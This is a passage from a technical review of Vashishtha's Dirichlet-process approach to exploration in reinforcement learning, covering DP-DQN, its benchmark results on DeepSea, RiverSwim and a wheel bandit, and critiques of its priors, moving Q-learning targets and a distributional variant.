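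Under the bootstrap posterior, the rule with the highest expected welfare is the one that does best when all observations are weighted equally, because the random weights average to $1/n$. The choice changes only if the concentration is positive. Ye proves that the welfare lost by following the rule that is best under a posterior draw shrinks like $\sqrt{v/n}$, where $v$ measures the flexibility of the class of rules. No method can improve on this rate in general. The result assumes data from a randomised experiment, so it doesn't cover an agent that chooses its own actions.

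### Neural networks trained on real and invented points

Vashishtha uses the same idea to represent a neural network's uncertainty. Bayesian neural networks usually have a prior on their weights, which are hard to relate to anything a farmer knows. Here the prior is on the joint distribution of inputs and targets. To sample a network, the computer invents $T$ input–target pairs from the base distribution, draws posterior weights $p_i$ for the real and invented pairs, and trains the network to minimise

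$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+T}p_i\,\mathcal{L}_\theta(z_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\theta(z_i)$ is the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on the pair $z_i$. Another draw gives another network, and the networks disagree most where there are few real points.

In one test, 300 training points formed a ring around an empty disk. Vashishtha trained ten networks with $\alpha=10$ and 50 invented points spread over the whole area. The reported uncertainty scores correspond to a standard deviation between networks of about 1.2 in the disk and 0.2 on the ring. An ordinary ensemble, whose networks differ only in their random starting weights, scored about 0.27 in the disk. High uncertainty is sensible in the disk, but its size comes mostly from the prior, since the invented targets had a standard deviation of 1.5, while the true function stays between −1 and 1.

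### One value function per episode

When actions have later consequences, the agent needs more than the mean of the next reward. In a Markov decision process, the standard model, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a state $s'$. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total of this and all later rewards if the agent acts optimally from then on, with rewards $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for a discount factor $\gamma<1$. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained to match the targets

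$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Vashishtha's algorithm, DP-DQN, places a Dirichlet process prior on the distribution of whole transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. Before each episode, it generates 50 artificial transitions and trains the network on them and on small batches of stored real transitions. During the episode, the agent keeps the network fixed and takes the action with the highest value at every step. If the sampled network overestimates the value of a distant state, the agent heads there for the whole episode. An agent that occasionally acts at random would rarely make so many consistent choices.

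An earlier version in Vashishtha's thesis used the posterior given all stored transitions. The later paper drops this approach because it is slow and the prior's weight shrinks too quickly. With $\alpha=3$ and 100,000 stored transitions, most of them uninformative failures, the prior's expected weight in the posterior is 0.003%. DP-DQN replaces the number of transitions with a counter that grows at each training step by the average of $\min(1,|\delta|/\sigma)$, where $\delta$ is the error on a transition and $\sigma$ is the running standard deviation of the errors.

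Well-predicted transitions are meant to barely increase the counter. But the errors are measured relative to their own spread, so uniformly small errors increase it as much as uniformly large ones. If the errors were Gaussian, the counter would grow by about 0.63 per step, and the prior's share would be below 0.2% after 400 episodes of ten steps. The counter stays low only if most errors are tiny compared with a few large ones.

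DP-DQN differs from posterior sampling in other ways too. It draws new weights for the real transitions at every training step, so much of that randomness averages out within an episode, and only the invented transitions stay fixed. Each episode, the network starts from the previous episode's parameters and trains for only a few steps, for example ten on a 20-step problem. The agent therefore follows a network that has been pushed towards a new set of invented transitions, and successive networks are not independent draws.

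### DeepSea, RiverSwim and the wheel bandit

DeepSea is a grid with $N$ rows. The agent moves down one row per step and gets a reward of 1 only if it moves right at all $N$ steps. Each move right reduces the reward by $0.01/N$, and the action that moves the agent right varies from row to row. With $N=20$, random actions succeed about once in a million episodes.

In RiverSwim, the agent starts at the downstream end of six states, where it can collect 0.05 per step. Swimming upstream succeeds with probability 0.6 per step and leads to a reward of 1.

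The wheel bandit has contexts but no later steps. Each context is a random point in a disk. A safe arm always gives a reward of 1. The other four arms give 0 for the 81% of contexts near the centre. In the outer ring, one of the four gives 50, and which one depends on the quadrant.

The main comparison was with an ensemble of 20 networks, each with a fixed random network added to its output. The agent follows one network from the ensemble per episode. The table gives average results, and lower is better.

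| Problem | Measure | DQN or random exploration | Main competitor | Dirichlet process network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, $N=20$ | Episodes to solve | Not solved | 5,210 (ensemble) | 602 |
| DeepSea, $N=50$ | Episodes to solve | Not solved | Over 20,000 (ensemble) | 1,925 |
| RiverSwim | Episodes to solve | 44 | 7 (tabular posterior sampling) | 27 |
| Wheel bandit | Regret over 1,500 steps | 6,895 | 4,309 (ensemble) | 2,803 |

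On DeepSea with $N=20$, DP-DQN solved the problem in all ten runs and used 5 seconds of computing time, compared with 103 for the ensemble. It stores two networks instead of 60. Between $N=10$ and $N=50$, the number of episodes grew like $N^{1.45}$. With $\alpha\to0$, which removes the invented transitions, no run found the reward, the same failure as in Osband and Van Roy's two-arm problem.

The success on DeepSea depends on an optimistic prior. The invented rewards were uniform on $[0,1]$, with a mean of 0.5, while a step to the right gives a reward of $-0.0005$ when $N=20$. With invented rewards from $N(0,1)$, no run solved the problem. Vashishtha then replaced each invented reward with the largest of ten draws from $N(0,1)$, and every run succeeded, in 612 episodes on average. The largest of ten such draws has a mean of 1.54, so the prior was again optimistic, although the paper presents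 this as exploration from a zero-mean prior.

With $\alpha=3$, about 16 of the invented transitions carry 99% of the prior weight on average. For $N=50$ there are 5,000 combinations of state and action, so the optimism reaches most of them only because the neural network generalises from a few.

On RiverSwim, DP-DQN took almost four times as many episodes as tabular posterior sampling, which keeps a separate posterior for each state and action. There was no comparison with the ensemble. With invented rewards averaging −1, DP-DQN stayed at the downstream end in 80% of runs.

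On the wheel bandit, an agent that always played the safe arm would have a regret of 49 on each of about 285 outer contexts, or about 14,000 in total. The Dirichlet process network's regret is a fifth of that. The standard errors over five runs were 190 for this network and 829 for the ensemble, so their regrets differ by only about 1.8 standard errors. The prior also had a mean reward of 1 for every arm, the same as the safe arm's reward.

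A prior can reveal even more of the solution. In another test, a corridor called N-Chain, the agent must keep choosing the same action to reach the reward. The invented transitions for that action moved forward and gave a reward of about 1, while those for the other action moved back and gave about 0. The agent found the reward in its first episode in every run, unsurprisingly, since the prior contained the solution.

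### Targets that move

The Dirichlet process update requires independent draws from one fixed distribution, but Q-learning targets depend on the network's current estimates. Suppose a farmer harvests 0.5 in each of two seasons and the field ends up in the same state both times. With $\gamma=0.9$, if the estimated value of that state was 0.2 after the first season and 1.0 after the second, the targets are 0.68 and 1.40. They differ only because the estimate changed. Updating a Dirichlet process on both targets would treat that change as variation in the harvest and centre the posterior near 1.04, although the current target is 1.40.

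The remedy is to apply the posterior weights to the transitions and recompute every target. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Posterior Sampling via Learning Rate Randomization*, write the sampled value for a known reward $r(s,a)$, without discounting, as

$$Q(s,a)=W_0\,Q_0(s,a)+\sum_{k=1}^n W_k\big[r(s,a)+V(s'_k)\big],\qquad (W_0,\dots,W_n)\sim\mathrm{Dir}(n_0,1,\dots,1),$$

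where $Q_0$ is the prior value, $n_0$ its weight, $s'_k$ the state reached on the $k$-th visit and $V$ the current sampled value of that state. This is the weighted sum for a bandit arm with targets in place of rewards, and all $n$ targets change whenever $V$ does.

Their algorithm keeps old targets to save computation, which introduces a bias. To reduce the bias, it gives recent targets more weight or restarts in stages. For the staged version, they prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{H^5SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, with $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes. No comparable result exists for DP-DQN, and Vashishtha lists regret bounds as future work.

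DP-DQN recomputes the target for each transition it trains on, but it takes the next state's value from a slowly changing copy of the network. A true posterior sample would solve the Q-learning equation under one drawn distribution, and a few training steps don't reach that solution. The stored transitions also come from changing policies, so the joint distribution of state, action and outcome isn't fixed. Only the distribution of outcomes for a given state and action is fixed. Tabular posterior sampling relies on that distribution being fixed, and the Dirichlet counting rule remains exact there.

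Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) explain in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* that, for a fixed network, the targets are noisy observations of the Bellman operator, the function that turns one set of value estimates into the expected targets. A posterior learned from the targets therefore describes this operator, not the optimal values, and it changes with the network. The researchers look for a network whose values agree with the average operator under the posterior that network produces. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) proves that an agent without a model of the environment can still act optimally given its prior if its value function satisfies an equation of this kind.

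### Learning the distribution of long-run returns

Distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole distribution of the discounted total reward, called the return, instead of only its mean. Its basic equation is $Z(s,a)=R+\gamma Z(s',a')$ in distribution, where $Z$ is the random return and $R$ the immediate reward. Vashishtha's thesis proposes replacing it with

$$Z(s,a)=V\,\delta_{r}+(1-V)\,Z(s',a'),\qquad V\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,\alpha(s,a)).$$

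This has the same form as the rule that adds one reward to a Dirichlet process draw, so the thesis gives each state and action its own Dirichlet process and list of rewards. The random fraction $V$ plays the role of the discount factor.

In the new equation, however, $Z$ is a weighted collection of single rewards, so its spread measures variation in individual rewards rather than in their total. Its mean behaves like a discounted return with an average discount factor of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. If $\alpha(s,a)$ starts at 9, this factor is 0.9, but $\alpha(s,a)$ grows by 1 with each reward in the list. After 100 rewards the factor is 0.991, so the agent gives more weight to distant rewards merely because it has more data.

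The rule for updating the lists causes a more serious problem. After each step, the algorithm merges the list for the current state and action with the list for the next state and action, and stores the result in both. (The printed listing also never adds the new reward to any list, presumably by oversight.) Suppose late planting always yields 0.8, early planting always yields 0.2, and both lead to the same next state and action, whose own rewards we ignore. A late season puts 0.8 in the shared list, and the next early season copies it into the list for early planting. If the farmer alternates the dates and the lists keep repeated values, after four seasons on each date the lists average 0.58 for late planting and 0.57 for early planting, so the agent can hardly tell which date is better.

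The thesis reports no experiments with this algorithm and describes the computational analysis as ongoing work.
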